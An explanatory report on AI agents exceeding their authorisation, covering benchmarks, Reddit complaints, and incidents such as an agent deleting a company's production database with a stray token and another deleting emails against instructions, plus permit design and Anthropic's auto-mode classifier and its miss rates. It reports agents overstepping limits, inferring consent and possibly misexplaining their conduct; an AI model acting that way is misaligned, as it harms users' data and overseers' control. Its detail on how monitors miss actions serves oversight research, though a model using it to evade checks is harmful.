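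The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. OverEager-Gen's full set has 500 scenarios, which also vary in prompt style, number of files, distractions and traps. On that set, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios where the prompt didn't state the boundary. The rate was 2.6 percentage points lower where it did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The larger effect came from 76 paired scenarios that the designers selected by hand, and they describe it as an upper bound for sensitive cases. Results on this smaller set were also unstable. When the prompt didn't state the boundary, Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of scenarios in one round of testing and 6.6% in another.

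Operators still have good reason to write the limits down, since doing so takes little effort and agents with written limits overstepped less often in every comparison. However, the result does not support relying on written limits alone.

Agents overstepped at an average rate of 10.8% across about 7,500 runs on the full set. The rate varied widely by framework. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source framework that pauses to ask before continuing. The benchmark used fixed rules to flag overstepping. Two people who checked 50 runs found no overstepping that the rules had missed, but they considered 6 of the 25 flagged runs acceptable. The benchmark may therefore somewhat overstate the rate even for its own scenarios.

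### How SNARE selected its scenarios

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, focused their tests on the scenarios in which agents overstepped most. They ran four coding frameworks with five models each, 500 times per combination, and agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.80% to 57.20% depending on the combination of framework and model.

They first built a pool of 1,000 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overstepping and five ways for a user to give or withhold consent, from silence to an explicit refusal. Each combination of the two forms a cell, so there are 120 cells. The selection then worked as follows:

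1. Each cell starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution over its unknown rate of overstepping, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
2. After each run, the program updates the cell's distribution. It adds 1 to the first number if the agent overstepped and 1 to the second if it did not.
3. In each round, the program draws one random value from every cell's distribution and runs scenarios from ten cells. It gives priority to kinds of overstepping that have not yet had 15 runs, and then to the cells with the highest draws. No kind may supply more than 30 scenarios to the final set.
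4. Before each run, the program adds one or two small nudges towards overstepping, either in the prompt or in the files.

Suppose the agent has overstepped in six of ten runs in one cell and in none of ten in another. Their distributions are now Beta(7, 5), with an average of 58%, and Beta(1, 11), with an average of 8%, so the program will usually choose the first cell. This method, called Thompson sampling, finds failures efficiently but overrepresents them in the results. The minimum of 15 runs for each kind limits the distortion because it fixes how 360 of the 500 runs for each pair are allocated.

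The counting rule was also broader than OverEager-Gen's. It flagged a run if the agent triggered a trap, or if it added or deleted a file that the scenario had not provided for, even if the user would have accepted the change. Qu and colleagues call their figure an "elicitation rate, not prevalence", meaning that it measures how often their method could get agents to overstep.

| Test | Runs | How the designers chose the situations | Overall rate |
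|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | 6,864 | Real failures and variants of them, each with a pressure to overstep | 19.2% |
| OverEager-Gen | About 7,500 | Harmless coding requests with traps nearby | 10.8% |
| SNARE | 10,000 | Coding scenarios with added nudges, and extra runs where overstepping was common | 19.51% |

The near match between the rates in AuthorizationBench and SNARE is best treated as a coincidence, because they used different tasks and mostly different models, and counted different things. Their results also differ on whether the framework or the model affects the rate more. In SNARE, the framework accounted for 56% of the variation the statistical analysis explained, and the model for 21%. In AuthorizationBench, the average rate varied less between frameworks (18.1% to 19.7%) than between models (15.4% to 23.7%).

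A company choosing an agent framework could reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it used. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands had one of the lowest rates in OverEager-Gen, at 1.1%, and one of the highest in SNARE, at 42.8%. SNARE's broader counting rule probably explains part of the reversal, and differences in set-up may explain some of the rest.

### What users complain about

Users' reports avoid the artificial situations of a benchmark but have other biases. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read a sample, drew up categories of failure and used a language model to search for more. The taxonomy has 23 categories and covers how agents carry out delegated work. It excludes general complaints, service outages and problems the agent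 could not solve.

A language model then sorted the whole collection and found 4,367 posts that reported a failure, containing 6,623 separate instances. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of the model's labels were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

Three of the categories bear directly on permission:

- Acting outside the scope of the task made up 7.5% of the instances (498).
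- Taking a consequential action without asking made up 4.2% (276).
- Asking for permission unnecessarily made up 1.2% (81).

These figures are shares of complaints, not of tasks. If users had complained less about, for example, agents that run on without making progress (15.4%), the share for exceeding scope would have risen even if agents exceeded their scope just as often. The categories also overlap, because some of the explicit instructions that agents ignored (another 13.0% of complaints) will have been limits on what the agent was allowed to do.

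Complaints about agents failing to ask outnumbered complaints about agents asking too often by more than three to one. This ratio does not measure how often each problem occurs, because people are more likely to write a post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question.

Mittal and colleagues tested how well the Reddit posts reflect experience by surveying 73 frequent users of agents. Participants read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said which they had experienced. The ranking of failures on Reddit barely correlated with the ranking by participants' experience. Unaided recall was no more reliable. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure at the start of the survey, although many more recognised one when they read a description of it.

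The survey also suggests that users overlook some of the most serious failures. Participants rated bypassing a security control at 4.24 out of 5 for severity, and asking for permission unnecessarily at 1.93. They generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Acting without permission on something consequential was among the failures they thought both serious and hard to notice. User complaints may therefore undercount the most serious breaches.

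### Summer Yue's inbox

Incident reports cannot be used to calculate a rate either, but they show what access and instructions an agent had when it overstepped. Yue had asked her agent only for suggestions and told it to wait, but it was able to read, archive and delete the mail in her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had performed well for weeks on the test inbox.

IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a 23 February 2026 post in which a Meta AI director likened running to her computer to defusing a bomb. The agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again. It had broken the original instruction because it had lost that instruction, so its promise offers little protection.

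TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the entry's headline on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page states only that it "reportedly tried to delete" them. In both accounts, the agent acted outside its permissions.

Yue stated the limit in plain words, which the OverEager-Gen benchmark results suggest would help, but the agent still exceeded it on the larger inbox.

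### PocketOS's production database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database and the backups stored with it in a single call to Railway, which hosted them.

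The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. According to a summary of Crane's account on Bubbles, the agent found that its credentials did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for the access token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

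Nobody had deliberately given the agent access to the live database. It found a token that had broader permissions than its owner knew. Some details come from the agent's own explanation, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about them because a model's explanation of its conduct may be inaccurate. Whatever the agent was thinking, the token had excessive permissions and there was no confirmation step, and either flaw would have been dangerous with a careless employee too.

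PocketOS had more than 30 hours of disruption, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, and some of its clients could barely operate. It eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed both the agent and Railway's infrastructure. That seems fair, because the agent took an action far outside its assignment, and a token that could only change domains would have prevented it.

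### From a test rate to an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what she authorised, but their data do not support this claim for ordinary use. They built their tasks from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and every task contains a pressure to do so again. Most everyday tasks may contain no such pressure.

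A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of everyday tasks that contain a temptation, b the rate of overstepping in those tasks, and c the rate in all the others. The everyday rate is then:

r = q × b + (1 − q) × c

Suppose that agents act outside their permissions in 20% of tasks that contain a temptation, which is close to the benchmark result, and in 0.1% of tasks that don't. If 2% of everyday tasks contain a temptation, the everyday rate is about 0.5%. If 30% do, it is about 6%. The benchmarks estimate the first rate but don't measure how common temptations are in everyday tasks, which makes a twelvefold difference in this example.

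In some kinds of everyday work, agents could also overstep more often than the test rate suggests. AuthorizationBench's runs last five minutes at most, while people now leave agents working for much longer, and longer tasks offer more chances to overstep. The judge also misses any out-of-scope action that nobody listed in advance.

Even at a low rate of 0.5% per task, a user who delegates 100 tasks has about a 39% chance of at least one breach, assuming the tasks are independent. How much a breach matters depends on what the agent can access.

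Measuring how often agents exceed their permissions in everyday use would require a random sample of ordinary tasks, including uneventful ones. For each task, investigators would need the user's instruction, any standing limits and a complete log of the agent's actions. They would also need to ask users what they had meant to authorise, preferably before showing them the outcome. Incident databases and complaints omit uneventful tasks, so investigators can use them to count reported failures but not to calculate a failure rate.

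If the true rate is 0.5%, investigators would need a sample of about 19,000 tasks to estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. They would also need a more accurate judge than a benchmark does. If 50 of 10,000 everyday tasks involved real breaches, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tasks would raise about 100 false alarms. People would have to check the flagged tasks, along with a random selection of the others to find breaches the judge had missed.

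The companies that run agent platforms are best placed to collect such data. Mittal and colleagues propose that these companies share "delegation traces", records that pair what a user expected with what the agent did. The traces would often contain private mail or a company's code, so under the proposal platforms would release them only in a form that protects privacy.

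## How is a permitted use turned into rules that software can enforce?

To turn a permitted use into enforceable rules, an operator lists the actions and data the use requires and marks each one "allow", "ask" or "deny". The operator then runs a program outside the model that checks every action against the list. The program applies the rules exactly, but only to facts it can look up, such as the amount of a payment or the name of a file.

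Suppose a shop's policy allows an agent to draft and send customer refunds for faulty or missing goods, but requires a manager to approve large refunds. The policy sets no amount for "large" and no limit on where the money may go, so a program cannot enforce it as written.

### From a sentence to a permit

1. The shop states the purpose and its limits. The agent returns money for faulty or missing goods. It does not handle exchanges or goodwill payments.
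2. The shop lists the actions and data the task needs. The agent has to read the order and the customer's messages, draft a refund, send it and email a confirmation. It has no need to see other customers' orders.
3. The shop marks each action allow, ask or deny. "Ask" pauses the action until a named person decides.
4. The shop denies everything else by default.
5. A program called a gateway gives the agent a token, a kind of digital key, for one order. The token stops working after 15 minutes, so it is of little use to anyone who finds it later.
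6. The gateway checks each action before it happens. Only the gateway can reach the payment service, so the agent has no other way to send money.
7. The gateway records each request, the rule it applied, the decision and the name of any approver.

Listing only what the task needs applies the principle of least privilege. According to Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025), the company applies this principle to its agents and does not let them run in its own environment if it cannot monitor them. Microsoft (2026) also previewed time-limited access to application roles, as an alternative to permanent access, in the December update on Entra, its identity and access service.

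The agent should have its own account. In guidance published in July, Microsoft (2026) notes that agents chain actions across several systems without a person approving each step. An agent that runs under an employee's account can use everything the employee can. With a separate account, the shop can restrict the agent without locking out the employee.

The shop's permit might look like this:

| Resource | Action | Rule | Conditions | Expiry |
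|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and customer's messages | Read | Allow | Only the order in the open case | When the case closes |
| Refund draft | Create or edit | Allow | Only for that order | When the case closes |
| Payment service | Send refunds of up to £50 per order and £500 per day | Allow | Reason is faulty or missing goods; order is under 60 days old; money goes to the original card; refunds do not exceed the price paid | 15 minutes after the token is issued |
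| Payment service | Send a refund above either limit | Ask Helen Price, head of customer service | Same as above | 24 hours after her approval |
| Customer's email address | Send a confirmation | Allow | Only the address on the order | When the case closes |
| Anything else | Any | Deny | None | None |

The whole permit ends on 31 March unless Price renews it, and she can withdraw it earlier.

The payment rules come down to a short calculation. Let x be the refund the agent requests, p the price the customer paid, r the refunds already made on that order, and d the refunds the agent has sent that day without approval. The gateway then works through three rules in order:

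- Deny the refund if a condition fails or if r + x > p.
- Otherwise, ask Price if r + x > £50 or d + x > £500.
- Otherwise, allow it.

Including r stops the agent from avoiding approval by splitting a £180 refund into four payments of £45.

### Four requests to the refund agent

A customer sends a photo of a cracked £30 mug that she bought ten days ago. The agent has already sent £120 in refunds that day. The new refund is below £50 and brings the daily total to £150, so the gateway sends the money and records the decision.

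Another customer returns a torn coat that cost £180. The gateway pauses the refund and shows Price the order, the amount and the agent's reason. If she approves, the gateway issues a token for that order and amount only, so the agent cannot reuse her approval for another refund.

A third customer says that his £45 kettle never arrived, and asks for a refund to a new bank account because someone has stolen his card. The gateway denies the refund, even if his message leads the model to request it. This rule stops a fraudster who tells the same story, but it also makes an honest customer wait for a member of staff.

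The shop did not foresee that a customer might report a broken £40 lamp after her bank had already reversed the payment. The shop has made no refund on the order, so r is zero. Every condition in the permit holds, so the gateway allows the refund and she receives her money twice.

Default-deny did not help with the lamp because sending a refund was on the list of allowed actions. It blocks actions that nobody foresaw, but it still permits an allowed action when unforeseen circumstances make that action wrong. The spending limit still caps the damage, since the agent cannot send more than £500 a day without approval. The shop could allow refunds only when no bank dispute exists, but the gateway would then need access to the dispute records.

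### How users specify rules and systems derive them

The shop could write its permit line by line, but most people who use a general assistant won't, and their wishes differ. A company-wide rule might let an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines, which would frustrate a traveller who books through a small agency.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let permissions vary by user. The review, carried out from April to early June 2026, classifies each system by how users specify a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from that policy, and how it enforces those rules. The counts below overlap because some systems use several approaches.

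| Stage | Approaches, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| Specify | Plain language (6); fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never" (5); no direct input from the user (5); labels for private and public data (3); structured rules (2); the user's own program code (1) |
| Derive | Use the user's rule exactly (9); have a model predict the rule from the request or context (7); have a model translate a written policy (4); translate it with a fixed program (2); no translation (1) |
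| Enforce | Fixed program (12); a model that judges compliance (3); code that a model writes for each request (3); the user's decision at the time (3); code that a model writes once from the policy (1); the tool's own provider (1); the agent's voluntary compliance (1) |

Perfect enforcement does not correct an error made in deriving a rule. If Price writes that "small refunds are fine" and a model translates "small" as £200, a fixed program will allow refunds of £200. She can catch the mistake only if the system shows her the figure.

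Predicting a user's wishes saves more effort but adds more uncertainty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that older ways of granting permission suit agents badly. A phone app can request access when a user installs it, because its needs are known by then, but an agent's data needs often become clear only partway through a task. Asking each time would interrupt the user constantly.

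Wu and colleagues asked 205 people whether they would share various data with an assistant in imagined situations, and built a model to predict their answers. Its accuracy was 85.1% overall and 94.4% for its highest-confidence predictions, but 66.9% without a record of a person's earlier choices. An error rate of about one in seven may be tolerable for sharing film preferences, but not bank details. Real choices could also be harder to predict than answers about imagined situations.

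Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 systems. Twelve systems addressed keeping the user's work low, eleven addressed giving the rules a formal mathematical basis, and twelve addressed enforcing the rules by a fixed procedure, but none achieved all three. No system came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, although users may well learn what to forbid only by watching the agent work.

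### What the commercial walkthroughs found

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Where a product offered permissions, they granted access to a test Gmail account or a local folder, gave the agent tasks under each available setting, then revoked access and checked whether it had ended.

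The products mostly offered either frequent approval requests or automatic decisions with little user control. In ChatGPT's chat mode, users had to approve every action that a permission covered and could not do so in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and freely opened Gmail. Codex offered review by a model as an explicit option, off by default, but users could not set it separately for each tool.

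The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log marked the action as needing no approval, and Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. The problem recurred at least three times in June and July, and Michael and Roesner reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but the label led users to expect that they would be asked first.

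Claude Cowork had a different fault. A new session started without the old permissions, but a reopened session kept its folder access, and the app offered no way to revoke it. In the refund permit, this would be like closing a case but leaving its payment token active. These products change quickly, so the findings may not apply to current versions.

Fixed choices can also be too coarse. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 will ask for consent* (2025) describes preview versions in which users could choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. The choice covered six personal folders together, including Documents and Pictures, so someone who wanted help with one document had to give the agent access to all six.

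### Prompts, judging models and fixed controls

The shop has three ways to enforce its £50 limit. It can write the limit in the agent's prompt, have another model judge each refund, or program the gateway to check the amount.

| Means | What it can guarantee | What it costs in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | Nothing about any particular action | Very little; the agent can adapt to cases nobody described |
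| Model that judges actions | At most a measured error rate on the cases tested | Some harmless actions wait or fail |
| Fixed access control | That no action breaks the written rule, if every route passes through the control and its code is correct | Every exception needs a rule or a person |

An instruction in a prompt works only while the agent retains and follows it. Summer Yue's agent, for example, lost her instruction to wait. A customer's message can also contain competing instructions. But a prompt can cover matters that are hard to reduce to numbers, such as when to apologise or ask for another photo.

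A judging model can consider context that the gateway cannot. If the woman with the lamp mentioned her bank dispute in an earlier message, a judge might notice and stop the refund. It might also miss the mention, or reject an honest claim because the wording seems suspicious. Michael and Roesner cite research in which attackers defeated such models by adapting to their defences. A judge's error rate on ordinary requests is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform against a determined fraudster.

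The gateway's limit holds whatever the model reads or concludes, but only if the agent cannot edit the rules or find another way to send money. PocketOS lost its database through a token that gave more access than its owner knew. Isolating the agent can block some of these routes. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* describes Microsoft's execution containers, which run an agent in a separate environment and apply company rules to its use of files, applications and the network.

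TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft frena gli agenti AI con permessi dinamici e su misura* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar case on 10 October 2026, arguing that controls belong outside the model, where it cannot alter them. He is right about any limit that software can state exactly. The shop would still need judgement for other limits, because the gateway can check that the agent entered "faulty goods" as the reason but not that the mug was broken.

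### Wanted and unwanted deletions

A fixed control can reliably block an agent from accessing a file, but once the agent has permission to delete files, the same control cannot distinguish deletions the owner wants from those she doesn't.

Suppose the shop adds permission to delete refund drafts. One draft is a duplicate that Price wants deleted. Another contains the only copy of her notes on a disputed claim. In both cases the gateway receives the same three facts, which are the requester (the refund agent), the action (delete) and the target (a refund draft). A rule based only on those facts must either allow both deletions or block both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

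It would help if the gateway also checked whether a person had edited the draft or whether an identical copy existed. Even then, Price might want to keep a duplicate as evidence or discard her own notes, so someone has to ask her and record an approval that names the draft.

The shop can also make mistakes reversible. Microsoft's December update on Entra includes a preview feature that blocks the permanent deletion of critical objects, such as those that control access, for seven days after someone first deletes them. The delay applies to both wanted and unwanted deletions, and gives people time to restore what they need. A short delay before each refund would likewise give the shop time to cancel mistaken refunds, since money is hard to recover once it reaches a customer's card.

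### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

Microsoft is building task-limited permits into its business products. Abdo (2026) announced the plan on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. A preview of one part, Dynamic Permissions, appeared in Entra in November.

In the intended design, an agent starts with no authority or the minimum it needs. It then receives permissions for an approved task, and these permissions can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends. For example, an agent that checks expense claims could read them but not approve payment. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) adds that company-wide policies prevent an agent from obtaining authority its user lacks, and that higher-impact actions can require human approval.

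Permissions that are appropriate at the start of a task may become dangerous later, for example if the expense agent opens a document containing a planted instruction. Microsoft's system therefore reassesses the agent's risk as it works. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), it can then limit the agent to reading, narrow what it can reach, require a person's approval or stop the agent. Fixed controls carry out the response, but the risk assessment that triggers it can be wrong.

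The preview included only part of the full design. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, tried it on 17 November and found tools that detected excessive permissions and corrected them on supported resources. Administrators could also list pairs of roles that no single account may hold, such as creating invoices and approving payments. Many types of resource were unsupported, and some applications returned the message "Unable to check". Bradley cautioned that the new page did not by itself demonstrate the whole process of an agent gaining permissions for a task and losing them afterwards.

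A company that adopts such a system still has to decide which permissions each task needs. For the refund agent, the company must set the £50 limit and the rule about the original card before software can grant access for a single case.

### When an agent delegates to another agent

An agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent. For example, the refund agent could have a sub-agent examine photos of damaged goods. A safe rule is to give the sub-agent only the permissions that the first agent already holds and that the smaller task requires. The sub-agent can then read the photos for one order but cannot send money, even though the refund agent can.

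The conditions have to pass down to the sub-agent too. Its access should end no later than the refund agent's, and withdrawing one permit should end access for both. If the refund agent created three payment sub-agents, each with its own £500 daily limit, together they could send £1,500, so the gateway has to count all their refunds towards one total.

An agent can also get around its limits by delegating to an agent with wider permissions. Suppose the shop also has a finance agent that pays suppliers by bank transfer. The refund agent, which may pay only the customer's original card, could ask the finance agent to send £45 to the new account from the kettle message. The finance agent would be using its own valid permission, but the money would go to an account that the refund permit forbids. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The shop can prevent it by checking the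 permissions of both the agent that began the request and the agent that carries it out.

Microsoft's rule that an agent cannot exceed its user's authority works well for an employee's assistant. It doesn't fit a refund agent if "user" means the customer, because customers have no authority to issue refunds. The agent acts for the shop, so the shop's permit has to set the upper limit on the agent's authority. Similarly, Michael and Roesner argue that customer-service agents serve people with conflicting aims and must not let any one of them determine the agent's permissions.

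Separate roles offer only partial protection once agents can direct one another. A shop could let one agent create refunds and another approve them, but if the first agent controls the second, it can get its own refunds approved. Hayete Gallot, who leads Microsoft's security business, warned that agents can "collaborate and collude", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. Price's approval is a stronger check as long as the agents cannot give it on her behalf.

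Research on permissions has paid little attention to such arrangements. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only GuardAgent addressed malicious users in settings with several users or agents. Companies can at least record delegation. Microsoft's (2026) November update on Agent 365, its service for managing agents, describes logs that show, on supported platforms, what an agent was asked to do, which other agents it called and whether it succeeded. Such a log would help the shop trace a payment to the refund agent, but stopping the payment would have required a check beforehand.

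## Who should approve an agent's action: a person, a standing rule or another model?

The right approver depends on the action. A standing rule works well for actions that are always or never acceptable, and another model can check the many routine actions in between. People should decide only the few actions that could do serious damage and are hard to undo, because they pay less attention when they have to review everything. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, and much of it from Anthropic, which tested its own product.

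### Approval fatigue

Agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped less often when they consulted the user, but that user was simulated and never tired of questions, as real users do. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its August figure was 97%. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as approval requests accumulate.

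A high approval rate alone does not prove fatigue. If 97 of every 100 requests concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. Anthropic therefore compares these requests with plans, in which Claude sets out what it will do before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans. They probably read plans more closely, but they may reject one because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would notice a dangerous step.

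Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find approval requests tiresome. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request did not give the user enough information to judge it, and some reports involved both.

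Even an attentive user may have too little information to judge a request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but its effects depend on what the script contains.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

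For a controlled test published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

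The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

A tester would have added little as a second check. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. If either auto mode or a tester could have blocked a command, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

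Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers.

The testers were also not protecting their own code. A developer who could lose a month's work may look harder, and will know better which files matter. But working developers may also be busier and more used to the requests, so the test could understate or overstate how well they review commands. The test did not measure how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still too large to dismiss, but it applies to hurried review of obvious dangers. It does not show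 how well an expert would make one important decision with time to consider it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use.

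### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, actions fall into three tiers:

1. Auto mode allows tools that can only read or search, along with any action that the user's own narrow rules allow. It sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the classifier.
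2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that people can review them later through version control, the software that records changes to a project.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons through it step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions clear the first stage, so the second stage, which is slower and takes more compute, is rarely needed.

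When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person. The classifier also checks any work that Claude delegates to a sub-agent, because the sub-agent's classifier would otherwise treat Claude's instruction as a request from the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the exact commands the agent would run. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but mistaken explanation, such as that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, could lead it to allow a dangerous action. It does not receive tool results either, because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

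Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for. Even with the chosen design, the classifier cannot distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it invented in a case like the "cancel my job" request.

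By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some configurations, including one for US health-privacy rules, still started with manual approval. Codex has an optional model review called Auto-review.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the complete system on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls and let through 17% of the overeager actions. It also let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

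The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents nine misses in 52. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion from a small sample, gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is 0.196 ± 0.102, so the data are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. This calculation assumes that the 52 actions were a random sample of overeager actions, but they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out any action that nobody noticed.

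The effect of these rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous:

- The check stops about 8 of the 10 dangerous calls (10 × 0.83 = 8.3).
- It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones (9,990 × 0.004 = 40).

Only about one in six blocked calls would then be dangerous, even though the false-positive rate is very low. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, the check would stop 83 of them and still block about 40 harmless ones, so two in three blocked calls would be dangerous.

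In the same example, the first stage alone would stop about nine of the 10 dangerous calls and block roughly 850 harmless ones, since it missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The second stage removes about 810 of those false alarms but lets about one more dangerous call through. That seems reasonable for routine coding, where a false alarm usually leads to one retry, but it would be a poor trade if the extra miss could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

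A count of blocks is a poor measure of safety. Anthropic notes that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of being blocked by mistake, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

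In most of the misses Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but had not mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

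Anthropic has changed the classifier since March. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks it had missed, mainly by giving it more information about the project. The classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

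### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The requests asked an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear stored files. They varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could affect and how much was at stake. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belonged to other people. For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the agent was allowed to change.

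The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 exceeded the user's authorisation, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0%. Another model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from the second tier. In 93 of the 253 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows by design. The classifier never checked those edits, 51 of which were unauthorised. It checked the other 160 actions and missed 64 of the 91 that were unauthorised, or 70.3%. The unchecked edits therefore account for about 11 points of the difference.

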